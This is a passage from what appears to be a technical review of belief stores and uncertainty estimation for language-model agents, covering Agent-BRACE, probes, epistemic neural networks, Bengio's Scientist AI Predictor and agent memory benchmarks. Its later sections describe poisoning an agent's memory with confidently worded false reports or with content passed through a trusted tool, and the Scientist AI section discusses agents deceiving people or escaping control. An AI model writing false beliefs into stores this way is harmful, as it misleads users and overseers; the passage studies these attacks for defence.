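On average, the separate belief model clearly helps. Going from seven labels to two lowers performance by 4.5 points with the smaller model and 14 with the larger, so the finer degrees of certainty seem to matter. Using a plain summary lowers performance by 33 or 34 points, but this exaggerates the effect because the summarising model was also frozen. Compared with a frozen model that wrote labelled statements, the plain summary does 11 or 12 points worse.

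Agent-BRACE doesn't always do better. On cooking tasks with Qwen3-4B, it completed 69.0%, compared with 75.5% for the single trained model and 69.5% for the untrained model. Removing the rewards for tracking and correctness raised the cooking score to 82.0% but lowered the average over all three games to 75.3%. A belief list that the judge rates as better therefore doesn't always lead to better decisions.

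Agent-BRACE also relies on help that the single model doesn't require. People chose the topics that every list must cover, such as a room's exits and the inventory's contents, and the belief model first learned the format by imitating GPT-5.4 mini. Without this help, the average with Qwen3-4B was 69.3%, below the single model's 74.0%. On ALFWorld, the simulated household, the complete system led by only 30.7% to 27.9%.

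The labels are informative at the top of the scale. The judge found at least 95% of "confirmed" statements and 91% of "almost certain" ones to be true. Overall, the Brier score improved from 0.40 to 0.28 over an episode, but the paper wrongly describes 0.28 as below 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. The score is poor partly because the scoring rule treats "unknown" as a probability of zero. An agent that doesn't know whether a door is locked isn't claiming that it is unlocked, and more than half of the statements labeled "unknown" were true.

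### Memory with and without beliefs

Part of the benefit of a belief list may come simply from keeping notes. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing a memory of what the agent had seen with the same memory plus beliefs about what it had not seen.

They wrote a separate program for each of three text games. In ALFWorld, the program starts by giving equal probability to every place where the game could have put an object. If a mug could be in any of eight cabinets, each gets 1/8. When the agent finds two of them empty, the program sets those to zero and raises the other six to 1/6. The agent can query the program for the mug's location at any time without using up a move, and it receives the most likely places with their probabilities. Unlike Belief-State Engine, this design keeps the history visible to the language model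 and lets the model decide when to consult the store.

When asked about a mug it hasn't seen, an agent with memory alone can only answer that nobody has observed it yet. Agents with beliefs did consistently better than agents with memory alone, for both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B and on both games in the comparison. The researchers plot these results as reward against moves taken.

However, the belief program also had the advantage of including the game's rules about where each kind of object could be. In one task, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find an egg that was in the garbage can. Without the belief program, the agent ran out of moves searching places where the game never puts eggs, such as drawers and stove burners. The program's answer excluded those places. A fairer comparison would have used a memory with the same list of permitted places, since a program can store this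 general knowledge about the game without any probabilities.

A second experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the probabilities. Kumar and colleagues changed ALFWorld so that some places were much more likely than others to hold a given object. (With ten possible places, their rule gives the most likely place a 42% chance and the next 18%.) One version of the store listed the remaining places with their probabilities, and another listed the same places in random order without numbers. Agents had similar success rates with both versions, but those given the probabilities needed noticeably fewer moves.

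In both experiments the store started from accurate probabilities, because the researchers built it from the game's placement rules. They acknowledge that they have not shown how a system could learn such beliefs in a realistic setting. The benefit also depended on task difficulty. Sonnet gained only a little speed on two games it had already nearly mastered, but it improved substantially on BabyAI, a navigation game in which the agent sees only part of a grid.

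### When estimation and control can be designed apart

Control theory has a precise result about separating beliefs from actions, called the *separation principle*. Its classic case is a system with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and costs that grow with the square of the error. An autopilot that holds a ship on course with an unreliable compass is roughly of this kind. One engineer can design a filter that turns the readings into a best estimate x̂ of the ship's heading, without knowing the costs. Another can design the steering rule

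u = −K · x̂

where u is the rudder setting and K is a fixed set of numbers, computed as if the heading were perfectly visible. The combination is optimal. It doesn't matter how noisy the compass is, because K stays the same, and it doesn't matter how the ship steers, because turning the rudder makes the compass neither better nor worse.

This arrangement fails in Tiger. After one noise from the left, the best estimate is that the tiger is on the left. An agent that treats this estimate as certain opens the right door and loses 6.5 points on average, so the filter has to pass on the whole distribution. The best action also depends on how accurate the filter's evidence is. At a belief of 0.97, an agent with 85% accurate hearing should listen again, as the earlier calculation showed. An agent with the same belief and rewards but only 60% accurate hearing should open the door, because another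 noise would add too little information to justify the penalty for listening.

Listening changes only what the agent knows. Kumar and colleagues call such actions epistemic, as opposed to pragmatic actions, which advance the goal directly. Many actions do both. For example, opening a cabinet reveals its contents and is also the first step in taking something out. Control theorists call this *dual control*, and choosing these actions well requires considering what information they will give the estimator.

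A weaker separation holds for every POMDP. The Bayes filter doesn't use the rewards, and its update is correct whichever action the agent chose and for whatever reason. If both teams know T and Z and the policy receives the whole distribution, one team can write the filter and another the policy without reducing the best expected reward the agent can achieve. This is the sound part of the argument for Belief-State Engine, but it doesn't ensure that a language model will choose in line with the probabilities it receives.

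Even the weaker separation can fail when the belief tracker is a trained network with limited space for its text. The network learns from the observations that the policy's actions produce, so a policy that never opens cabinets gives it little practice at updating beliefs about their contents. It also has to leave some information out, and what it can safely omit depends on the policy's upcoming decisions. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) treats belief tracking and action selection as coupled processes.

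Agent-BRACE scored about 22 points lower with its belief model frozen, but this may be only because poor beliefs lead to poor decisions. Singh and colleagues froze a belief model that had learned little more than the format. In the complete system, the belief model's correctness score rose from about 0.2 to 0.65 during joint training. To find out whether the two parts have to learn together, somebody would have to train a belief model separately to the same accuracy, freeze it, and then train a policy to use it.

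## Separately trained estimators of uncertainty

A designer can also leave the knowledge in a network's weights and train a separate component to estimate how certain each answer is. This takes less work than building a store, because nobody has to decide what counts as a fact or write it down. However, the estimate also comes from weights, so people can read it but can't inspect or correct its basis.

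### Probes

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and leaves the model unchanged. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a number and adds up the results. To train a probe to detect missing knowledge, researchers need examples with labels showing which uncertain tokens reflect ignorance and which reflect a free choice of words, as in the sentence about Sweden's lakes. Ordinary text has no such labels, because nobody knows the true probability of each next word.

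Ahdritz and colleagues used a much larger model in place of the true probabilities. Larger models trained with more computation generally predict text better, so they should have less epistemic uncertainty. If a small model hesitates over the next word and the larger one doesn't, the word was probably knowable. If both hesitate, the text probably allows several continuations. The researchers measured hesitation by entropy:

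H = −Σ_t p(t) · log p(t)

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads over more tokens.

They picked positions where the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3, and trained the probe to distinguish those where the larger model's entropy was close to zero from those where it was also between 2 and 3. Leaving out the cases in between made the task easier. To stop the probe from relying on simple cues, such as a full stop before the word, they balanced the preceding tokens across the two groups. The text came from Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended, because a large model that had memorized an article would be confident for the wrong reason.

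For a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, judged against one with 30 billion, a linear probe reached an AUC of 0.94. The best threshold on the small model's own entropy was right only about 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The same probe, trained only on Wikipedia, reached 0.88 on questions and answers from Stack Exchange, 0.82 on computer code and 0.79 on proceedings of the European Parliament. Ahdritz and colleagues call this nearly as good, which seems to overstate the result, since the probe ranks 6% of pairs wrongly at an AUC of 0.94 and 21% at 0.79. Still, a probe that had learned only patterns specific to encyclopaedia writing would not have done this well on code.

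In earlier work, Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned large models to predict whether their own answers would be right. The predictions remained accurate on unfamiliar kinds of question, and larger models did better. The questions each had one known answer, so nearly all the uncertainty was epistemic and the work avoided the problem the probe was meant to solve.

The larger model can be confident and wrong. The two models in each pair had the same training data, so if many of their documents had copied the wrong date for the footbridge, the larger model could be confident about 2013. The probe would then correctly learn that the year is knowable, but nothing in the system would detect that 2013 is wrong. The tests also covered only tokens the small model was unsure about, so they give no evidence about falsehoods it is confident about.

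### Epistemic neural networks

Another way to detect missing knowledge is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting points. The networks tend to agree where the data determine the answer and to disagree elsewhere. However, Ahdritz and colleagues note that such ensembles have been difficult to scale to modern language models.

In *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021), Osband and colleagues get varied predictions from one network by giving it a random extra input z, the *epistemic index*. A program runs the same question with several values of z and compares the results. If every run gives a probability of 50%, the network is treating the outcome like a fair coin toss. If half the runs give nearly 0% and half nearly 100%, the average is still 50%, but the variation shows that the network lacks knowledge.

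The index can go into a small added network, called an *epinet*, instead of the main one. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) gives the formula

output(x, z) = μ(x) + σ_learned(φ(x), z) + σ_prior(φ(x), z)

Here μ(x) is the main network's output for the input x, and φ(x) stands for some of its activations, such as those of the last layer. The designers set σ_prior at random and never train it, so the output varies with z from the start. Training adjusts σ_learned until the total fits the data for every z. This makes the learned part cancel the random part where there is plenty of data, but the variation remains where there is no data to constrain the total.

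A test of single predictions can't show whether this variation is right, because it sees only the average over z. Predictions about several outcomes together can. The observer who has seen one head in two tosses and the one who has seen twenty in forty agree on 50% for the next toss, but they disagree about the chance of two heads in a row:

(2/4) × (3/5) = 0.30

(21/42) × (22/43) ≈ 0.26

The observer with less evidence gives the higher number because a first head would change that observer's mind more about the coin. Multiplying an ordinary network's separate predictions gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in both cases. An epistemic network multiplies first and averages afterwards:

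p(y₁, y₂) = average over z of p(y₁ | z) · p(y₂ | z)

If half of the indices give heads a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the prediction for heads on one toss is 0.5, and the prediction for heads on two tosses is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41. A coin known to be fair would also give 0.5 for one toss, but only 0.25 for two. A joint prediction therefore contains information about the weight of evidence, which most language models got wrong in the coin experiments.

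Most of the language-model work that Ahdritz and colleagues describe is small-scale. Researchers have attached epinets to BERT, an early language model, for standard tests of sentence classification, and have used epinets during fine-tuning to choose the training examples a model knows least about. The models generally had at most 100 million parameters, the tasks were simple, and the test data resembled the training data. In other settings, the method had limited success. These results don't show that an epinet could distinguish ignorance from free choice of words in a paragraph of ordinary text.

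### Averaging over theories

Probes and epinets add uncertainty estimates to a network trained for another purpose. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose building a system around such estimates. They fear that capable AI agents will deceive people or escape human control, so they want a system, *Scientist AI*, that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. In their design, a world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions.

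The credence in a theory H, given the data D, follows from Bayes' rule:

P(H | D) ∝ P(D | H) · P(H)

P(H) is the *prior*, the credence in the theory before seeing the data. To find the probability of an answer y to a question x, the system averages over all the theories:

P(y | x, D) = Σ_H P(y | x, H) · P(H | D)

Suppose a drug has helped all of the first four patients. Theory A is that it helps half of all patients, and theory B is that it helps three quarters. Before the trial, A was twice as credible as B. The data have a probability of 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 under A and 0.75⁴ = 0.316 under B, so the credence in B rises to 0.72. The probability that the drug will help the next patient is

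0.28 × 0.5 + 0.72 × 0.75 ≈ 0.68

A system that simply adopted the better theory would answer 0.75 and ignore a substantial chance that it had picked the wrong one.

### From two parts to a predictor

No program can list every theory about the world, so a network has to approximate the sum. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give this job to a network called the Predictor. It receives a statement y and a context x and returns a probability Q(y | x). In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05. (LawZero is the non-profit organisation that Bengio founded to build the system.)

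Training should minimize a quantity that is zero only when the Predictor gives the Bayesian answer to every question. Part of this is a penalty for violating the law of total probability. Let z stand for the possible explanations of something, such as the different reasons why a blog might give a certain date. Then the Predictor's numbers should satisfy

Q(y | x) = Σ_z Q(z | x) · Q(y | z, x)

Training can reduce a gap between the two sides even when nobody knows the right answer. But consistent numbers can still be wrong, so the Predictor also has to fit the data.

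There are far too many possible explanations to check all of them, so a second network, the Explainer, proposes ones that seem relevant. The Predictor can answer directly or average over these proposals, which takes longer but should be more reliable.

In the 2025 design, one part produced theories and the other drew conclusions from them. In the 2026 design, the Explainer only suggests what to consider, and every probability comes from the Predictor, including those of the explanations. The world model is no longer a separate part but is implicit in the Predictor's weights. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, call the Explainer the generator and the Predictor the estimator. They argue that only the estimator has to be neutral, because a misleading argument from the generator does little harm if the estimator assesses it properly.

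The newer account also changes the training data, in a step called *contextualization*. A program marks each record either as a fact, such as a measurement or a proven theorem, or as something somebody said. For the footbridge, the data would contain "the council's website gave 2011" and "a travel blog gave 2013". Both records are true. The actual opening year is one of the unknowns that the Predictor has to infer, and the Explainer must always include "the bridge opened in 2013" among the possible explanations of the blog's claim. Another explanation is that the blogger made a typing error. If five more blogs repeat the date, one copied error could explain all six claims. Nous would count them as six independent reports, but a well-trained Predictor might not.

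This design separates certainty from the generation of ideas, but it stores both knowledge and certainty in the Predictor's weights. The training records include their sources, and the system can show which explanations it used for an answer. But to correct one belief permanently, a developer would have to change the records and retrain the Predictor. Starting from an existing language model would save computation, but Bengio and colleagues rule this out for the finished system and want to train the Predictor from random weights.

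### What exists so far

Bengio and colleagues report no experiments, and they give a list of requirements for contextualization rather than a finished algorithm. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales. The proposal is therefore a theory of how such a system should behave, with no published measurements of a trained Predictor.

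*Latent Coherence* tested seven ordinary language models against the same law. In one kind of question, a model read reports on a claim, along with each source's record of past reports. In separate conversations, it then gave four probabilities: that the claim was true, that a particular source was careful, that the claim was true if that source was careful, and that the claim was true if that source was careless. The last three imply a value for the first.

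For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct and implied answers differed by an average of only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively, although their developers had not trained them with Scientist AI's method. All seven models were nearly consistent on simple artificial questions that stated every number. When claims had several linked parts, some models had gaps even if the question stated every number. The gaps were largest when these questions described the evidence only in words. On those questions, Claude Haiku 5.5 had an average gap of 0.80 in log-odds, equivalent to the difference between 50% and 69%. Models that wrote longer reasoning were not more consistent.

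The test also casts some doubt on averaging over explanations. When a model's two answers were far apart, the implied answer was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it had the larger average error for Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each model had only 16 to 32 such cases, and a network trained for consistency might behave differently. But the Predictor's average can only be as good as the probabilities it assigns to the explanations, and those come from the same network as its direct answer.

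### Unfamiliar questions

An ordinary network can be confidently wrong about inputs that differ from its training data. The Predictor is also a network, and Bengio and colleagues accept that its direct answers may be unreliable on such inputs. They aim for "epistemic caution", meaning the Predictor should rarely be confident when the exact Bayesian probability doesn't justify it. For example, giving a probability above 95% when the exact answer is below 90% would be a failure.

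They prove that such failures become rare with enough training. However, the proof assumes that the Predictor's answers approach the exact ones on the questions people will ask, so it can't persuade anyone who doubts that a network will do well on unfamiliar questions. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), a talk about the project, Bengio said that such a system may withhold what it knows but won't lie. This, too, holds only in the limit of unlimited data and computation.

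Bengio and colleagues recommend safety margins for a system with limited training. If the Predictor's error is at most 5 percentage points and a designer wants to allow only actions with less than a 10% risk, the program should allow only those with an estimated risk below 5%. This works if somebody knows the size of the error, which is hard to know on unfamiliar questions. The paper leaves an explicit estimator of the error to future work.

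When an audience member asked which part of the plan might be difficult, Bengio named a different problem. The Predictor learns what "the bridge opened in 2013" means mostly from cases where the truth of such statements is unobserved, so the words could come to mean something else inside the network, such as "most people would say that the bridge opened in 2013". The reply is that a wrong meaning would fit badly with paraphrases, translations, measurements and everything else the statement has to explain. This seems plausible for a bridge, since a photograph or a building contract could settle the question. It is less convincing for a person's intentions, which nobody observes directly. Developers could test for the problem by checking whether the Predictor gives different answers to "X is true" and "an expert said X" when the expert is wrong.

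### Dependence on the prior

In the drug example, the answer of 0.68 depended on the starting assumption that A was twice as credible as B. If A had started out twenty times as credible, the answer from the same four patients would have been 0.55. More data reduce the difference. If the drug then helps 30 of the next 40 patients, both starting assumptions lead to an answer within 0.01 of 0.75.

Bengio and colleagues want a broad prior that favours theories with short descriptions and doesn't depend on what anyone would like to be true. They admit that the answers can still be wrong if the prior is bad or the data are insufficient, and they don't claim to protect against someone who designs the prior or selects the data to cause harm. More data can't make up for a prior that gives the true theory zero probability, so they also assume that the prior gives it some. Allowing theories in ordinary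 language, mathematics and computer code makes this more likely. The prior matters most for questions about new dangers, because there is little data on them, and these are among the questions for which people would most want a trustworthy Predictor.

An agent with BeliefMem or Nous also starts from numbers that somebody chose, but a person can read and change them. The prior chosen for the Predictor affects the network only through training, so checking whether the network learned it would be much harder.

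### Safety without goals

Even a Predictor with perfect probabilities could help someone make a poison. In the 2026 design, a program therefore asks the Predictor about the consequences of each answer before releasing it. If H is a harm that the designers want to prevent, the program withholds the answer when

logit Q(H | answer released) − logit Q(H | answer withheld) ≥ α

where α is a threshold set by the designers. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the procedure a 55% chance of working, and a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the user receives no prediction. If the risk without an answer were 1%, the difference in log-odds would be about 3.7.

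The check relies on the network that it is supposed to check. A Predictor that systematically underestimated harm would let its own dangerous answers through. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of training such a Predictor is at most

C · R

R is the largest share of dangerous networks among randomly initialized networks with about the same training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would need many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 people through 100 wrongly approved messages each. If a random network had an independent 1% chance of making each mistake, the probability of it making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

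But mistakes in a trained network are often related. One gap in its understanding of emotional dependence could cause it to approve all 10,000 messages. Bengio and colleagues say the figure is only illustrative and the theorem doesn't need independence, but without independence the example gives little reason to think R is small. Their argument about C is stronger. They forbid any training signal that depends on the effects of the Predictor's answers, so training never rewards a network for steering events. This removes one known source of hidden goals but doesn't show how large C is, and they acknowledge that nobody can compute R or C directly in practice.

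The theorem also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, or agents that use the Predictor to plan. A program that uses the Predictor to find which of a thousand actions would make the most money, and then takes that action, is pursuing a goal even though the Predictor isn't.

Publishing a prediction can also make it come true. If the system publishes a 90% chance that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure, while a published chance of 5% might keep the bank open. Both forecasts could be accurate, so accuracy doesn't determine which one to publish. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to the program around the Predictor. That program must follow written rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) looks for a rule that would leave no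 discretion in such cases.

Withholding an answer can also cause harm. If a doctor asks whether two drugs are dangerous together and receives no prediction, the patient may get both. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is harmless, and say that uses where it could cause harm would need a separate analysis.

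## Writing to the store: extraction, reliability and tampering

A store has to take in new information while the system is in use. In most of the designs described so far, a language model reads messages and documents and turns them into records. A program may then update the credences exactly, but if the generator made mistakes in the records, the updated credences can still be wrong.

### From a sentence to a record

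Suppose a colleague of Maria's tells an assistant, "I think Maria's in Manchester until June, though she still does Fridays in Leeds." Nous stores what it learns as an entity, an attribute and a value, so its language model might extract

(Maria, office, Manchester)

This leaves out the colleague's doubt, the end date, the exception for Fridays and the name of the person who said it. Some memory systems can store some of these details. Nous attaches a reliability to each claim and keeps the source text for every update, and Graphiti records when a fact was true. The Friday exception is harder to store because the language model has to choose an attribute for it before anyone has asked a question. If it chooses "travel habits", a program that looks up Maria's office for a Friday won't find the exception.

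Singh measured part of this loss with 30 facts about a software repository. The system could answer questions about all of them when the records were perfect, and about 97% of them when a language model had to work out the entity, attribute and value. Singh calls the 3% loss a minimum because the test gave the answering model every belief in the store, including any with the wrong attribute, which an ordinary search could have missed.

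Long conversations are much harder. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses written conversations between a chatbot and 20 invented users whose jobs, health, friends and tastes change over the years. It lists nearly 15,000 items that a memory ought to store. The chatbot also mentions false items that the user never confirms. GPT-4o compared the contents of each memory with the list.

| Memory | Listed items stored | Accuracy of everything stored | False items kept out | Updates made correctly | Questions answered correctly |
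|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 44.9% | 62.1% | 67.2% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 25.5% | 53.0% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 51.8% | 16.4% | 54.1% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 80.8% | 5.2% | 35.3% |
| Zep | not measured | not measured | not measured | 47.3% | 55.5% |

When a fact changed, the memories usually missed the change. Mem0 missed 74% of the updates and made a wrong one less than 1% of the time. Chen and colleagues trace this mainly to the first step, since a memory can't update an item that it never stored. The memory that stored the most listed items, MemOS, also let in the most false ones. The researchers then added irrelevant text until each user's history reached a million tokens. Mem0 now stored only 3.2% of the listed items. MemOS stored 81.9% but kept out only 28.9% of the false ones. (Some of the researchers work for MemTensor, the company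 that develops MemOS, so an independent test would be useful.)

Omissions do particular harm in a store that holds credences. If the language model skips the message about Manchester, the credence that Maria works in Leeds stays at 0.9, as if nobody had sent the message. Extraction is much more reliable on narrow tasks. Wang and colleagues report that the language model that writes Tether's memory recorded 99.8% of the links when users stated a dependency in the same session as the check it supported.

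### One thing or two

The footbridge calculation gave 2011 a credence of 0.86 on the assumption that the council and the blog were writing about the same bridge. If the town has one footbridge over the river and another over the railway, both dates may be right. The opposite mistake is to store "Maria", "M. Santos" and "our contact in Leeds" as three people when they are one, so that each record has only part of the evidence.

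To find records that might belong together, Nous compares the distributions of two entities on every attribute a that they share:

D = Σ_a [ KL(p_a ‖ q_a) + KL(q_a ‖ p_a) ]

KL again measures how far apart two distributions are. If D is low, the two entities are candidates for merging, and the program combines their distributions in a weighted average. Singh doesn't report how often this gives the wrong answer.

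Some likely errors follow from the formula itself. Two colleagues with the same employer and office have a D of 0 if the store holds nothing else about them. A record that gives Leeds 0.9 and another that gives Manchester 0.9 have a D of about 3.5, although both may describe Maria, before and after her move. Two records with no attribute in common also have a D of 0, because there is nothing to add up, so a program must also require some overlap. It should probably also give much more weight to an email address than to an employer, because few people share an email address.

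If the store mistakenly merges two colleagues' records, every later report about one changes the beliefs about the other. Someone can repair this by dividing the messages between the two people and recalculating, but only if the store has kept the original text behind each update, because the averaged distribution can't be separated on its own.

### Three pages, one source

As the copied blogs showed, Nous can settle on the wrong year if it treats copies as independent reports. Copies also make a program overconfident when no other source disagrees. Suppose three web pages repeat what one source published, and the source is right 65% of the time. Starting from even odds, the credence should stay at 0.65, but a program that counts every page multiplies the odds three times:

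(0.65/0.35)³ ≈ 6.4

This gives a credence of 0.86. If the program handled many claims this way, only 65% of those it held at 0.86 would be true. Ten copies would raise the credence to 0.998, but still only 65% of the claims would be true.

Many real cases lie between copying and independence. Two reporters at the same press conference share the speaker's mistakes, but each also makes separate mistakes in taking notes. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) worked out how much evidence such reports provide. In their model, two sources each produce three reports, and each report is right 65% of the time. The correlation between the errors of two reports from the same source is δ, which is 0 if the reports err independently and 1 if they are copies.

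The table gives the value of three agreeing reports from one source, and the credence they justify if we start from even odds. The last three columns show the average squared difference between the correct credence and the result of applying a simple rule to all six reports.

| δ | Worth in independent reports | Correct credence | Error if every report counts | Error if only each source's first report counts | Error if each source's majority counts once |
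|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.019 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.009 | 0.024 | 0.005 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.69 | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |

If a program knows which reports share a source, but not how strongly their errors are related, it would do best to take the majority answer from each source's reports and count it once. This rule is the worse choice only when the reports are nearly independent, and its largest error is still smaller than that of either alternative.

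Shao and colleagues also gave the reports to language models, along with δ and everything else needed for an exact answer. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which reasoned before answering, weighted the reports almost perfectly. Claude Haiku 5.5, with reasoning switched off, treated three agreeing copies as 2.9 independent reports. An instruction to count only the first report from each source made Haiku more accurate when the reports were copies, but made Opus and Sol less accurate when the reports were independent. These results are a best case for the stronger models, because in a real store δ is rarely known and it is often unclear which reports share a source.

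News outlets often share sources. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of articles in a sample of 200,000 English articles had a near-copy from another outlet. The true share must be higher, because many of the matching articles were outside the sample. The paper also tested whether copies persuade language models, using false claims about invented people. The small model Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three identical reports from different outlets. For phi4, a model with 14 billion parameters, acceptance rose from 21% to 90%. Adding a note that all three reports came from one wire story made little difference to these two models, but it lowered acceptance by Gemini 2.5 Pro from 76% to zero.

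Removing the copies before the model saw them worked better. In a stream of about 15,000 real articles with inserted claims, phi4 had accepted between 57% and 67% of the copied false claims. When a program showed it only one report from each group of copies, it accepted 9%, and its acceptance of true claims fell by only 2.4 points. But the program has to recognise the copies, and comparing the wording found none of those that a language model had rewritten. A second method, which checks whether a report names any people or places missing from the earlier one, caught most of the rewritten copies, but it recognised only 17% of the real articles that drew on the same source without copying it closely. Comparing texts is therefore a poor substitute for a record of where each report came from.

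The problem also arises in systems with several agents. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that three agents may provide much less independent information than their three messages suggest if they share a model, a document collection or an earlier tool result. If all three read the blog's date for the footbridge and write it to a shared store, the store receives three reports that all come from the same blog.

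### Reliability from wording

Even independent reports need a reliability score. The language model in Nous estimates it from how sure the speaker sounds. Statements that Singh wrote to sound confident scored 0.95 on average, while hedged ones scored 0.23. The difference was almost as large in a second test with more varied phrasing, so the model wasn't just matching a few stock words.

This is useful when speakers are honest and know how much they know. But whoever writes a message chooses its wording, and so controls the reliability it receives. When Singh wrote false statements in a confident style, the same model gave them an average reliability of 0.96. This shows that judging reliability by wording can't protect a store from someone who deliberately writes false statements. It doesn't show that any product in use would fail, because Singh both wrote the statements and built the system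 that rated them. Naming an authority has a similar effect when a language model reads evidence directly. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports that a claimed source changes how much weight the model gives the evidence, even if nothing confirms the source.

Singh's remedy is to set an upper limit that depends on where the report arrived:

r = min(trust in the source, confidence of the wording)

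A hesitant message gets a low reliability rating even if its source is trusted, and a message from an unknown website can't get a high rating however confident it is.

In simulations, four trusted reports established a true belief, and then up to fifty false reports arrived from a source with a trust of 0.2. With the limit in place, the false reports never overwrote the belief in any of the 400 trials run for each number of false reports. A memory that keeps the newest value and one that relies on wording both lost the true belief every time. A memory that keeps the most frequent value kept the true belief after three false reports but not after ten.

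The protection failed when the false content arrived through a tool that the system trusted. The content received the tool's high trust level and overwrote the belief every time. The attack's success rate fell back to zero only when the simulation traced the content to its untrusted origin. Singh describes this tracing as a requirement but doesn't implement it for a real system. The protection also depends on correct trust levels, which the simulation assumed but somebody would have to assign in practice.

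The second gap concerns true reports. When a true correction came from a source with a trust of 0.3, average accuracy on Singh's conflict scenarios fell from 100% to 54%, and accuracy in the scenarios with the most false reports fell to 21%.

### Why a distrusted report counts against itself

Part of the explanation for all these figures is the same feature of the update formula that turned hedged statements against what they said, although Singh doesn't draw this conclusion and credits the protection to the trust levels. With two candidate values, a report of reliability r multiplies the odds of its own value by

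r / (1 − r)

At r = 0.2 this is 0.25, so each false report from that source divides the odds of the false value by four. Fifty such reports therefore raise the probability the store assigns to the true value. This explains why the number of false reports made no difference, and why Singh found that the protection held at trust values up to 0.5 but failed above about 0.55.

A correction can lower the credence of a true value in the same way. Suppose the store gives an outdated value a credence of 0.9 and the new, correct value 0.1. A correction with a reliability of 0.3 multiplies the odds of the new value by 3/7, from 1:9 to 1:21. The new value's credence falls from 0.10 to 0.045, and the outdated value's rises from 0.90 to 0.955.

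The formula takes a reliability of 0.2 literally, as a source that is wrong four times out of five, and such a source would indeed be good evidence for the other value. But Singh's trust levels mean that the system has no reason to rely on the source, and an uninformative source should leave the odds unchanged. With n values, the multiplier against each alternative is

r(n − 1) / (1 − r)

which equals 1 when r = 1/n, the lower limit suggested earlier for hedged statements. With ten candidate values, a reliability of 0.2 gives a multiplier of 2.25, so reports from the same distrusted source would count in favour of what they say. A designer therefore can't choose one fixed limit for every attribute. The limit has to depend on the number of candidates, or the program has to shrink the multiplier itself towards 1.

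This would stop true corrections from doing damage, but they couldn't overwrite the belief, because no report from that source could. A program could still treat the disagreement as a reason to look for a better source, for example by asking Maria which office she works from.

Even a source that deserves only a little trust can make the program far too confident if the program treats its repeated reports as independent. With two candidates and a reliability of 0.6, each report multiplies the odds by 1.5, so fifty reports multiply them by 1.5⁵⁰, which is hundreds of millions. If the program knows that all fifty came from one source and counts them once, it multiplies the odds by only 1.5. The program therefore has to limit both the reliability of each report and the total contribution of each source.

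### Who may write

Users, tools, other agents and the generator itself may all write to a store. The generator's messages can easily introduce errors, as an example in *HaluMem* shows. The chatbot says it remembers that the user's friends Linda and Mark were supportive. The user thanks it and talks about Linda and Joseph, but the memory stores Mark as a friend. If a system like Nous extracted claims from the generator's messages, the generator could also raise the credence of its own beliefs by repeating them. With a reliability of 0.7 and two candidates, one repetition would raise a credence of 0.70 to 0.84, and a second would raise it to 0.93.

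Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, borrow a method from databases to keep such entries apart from accepted beliefs. A new record starts as a tentative one, which other agents normally can't see. A program accepts it after four checks:

1. The writer's confidence is at least 0.6, or the source has an authority of at least 0.9.
2. The record is valid at the present time.
3. It doesn't lose a conflict over the same attribute. If a newer value has arrived in the meantime, the program rejects the record. Otherwise the source with more authority wins, and a tie between different sources goes to the user.
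4. Nothing it derives from is waiting to be withdrawn.

The program also blocks irreversible actions, such as paying a refund, while certain tentative records are waiting for a decision. If somebody withdraws an accepted belief, a retraction cascade follows.

These checks barely use probabilities. Changing the confidence threshold from 0.6 to 0.3 altered none of the safety results. The outcome of a conflict depends on timing and rank, so if ten people who attended the footbridge's opening gave a different date from a higher-ranked council, the store would still keep the council's date.

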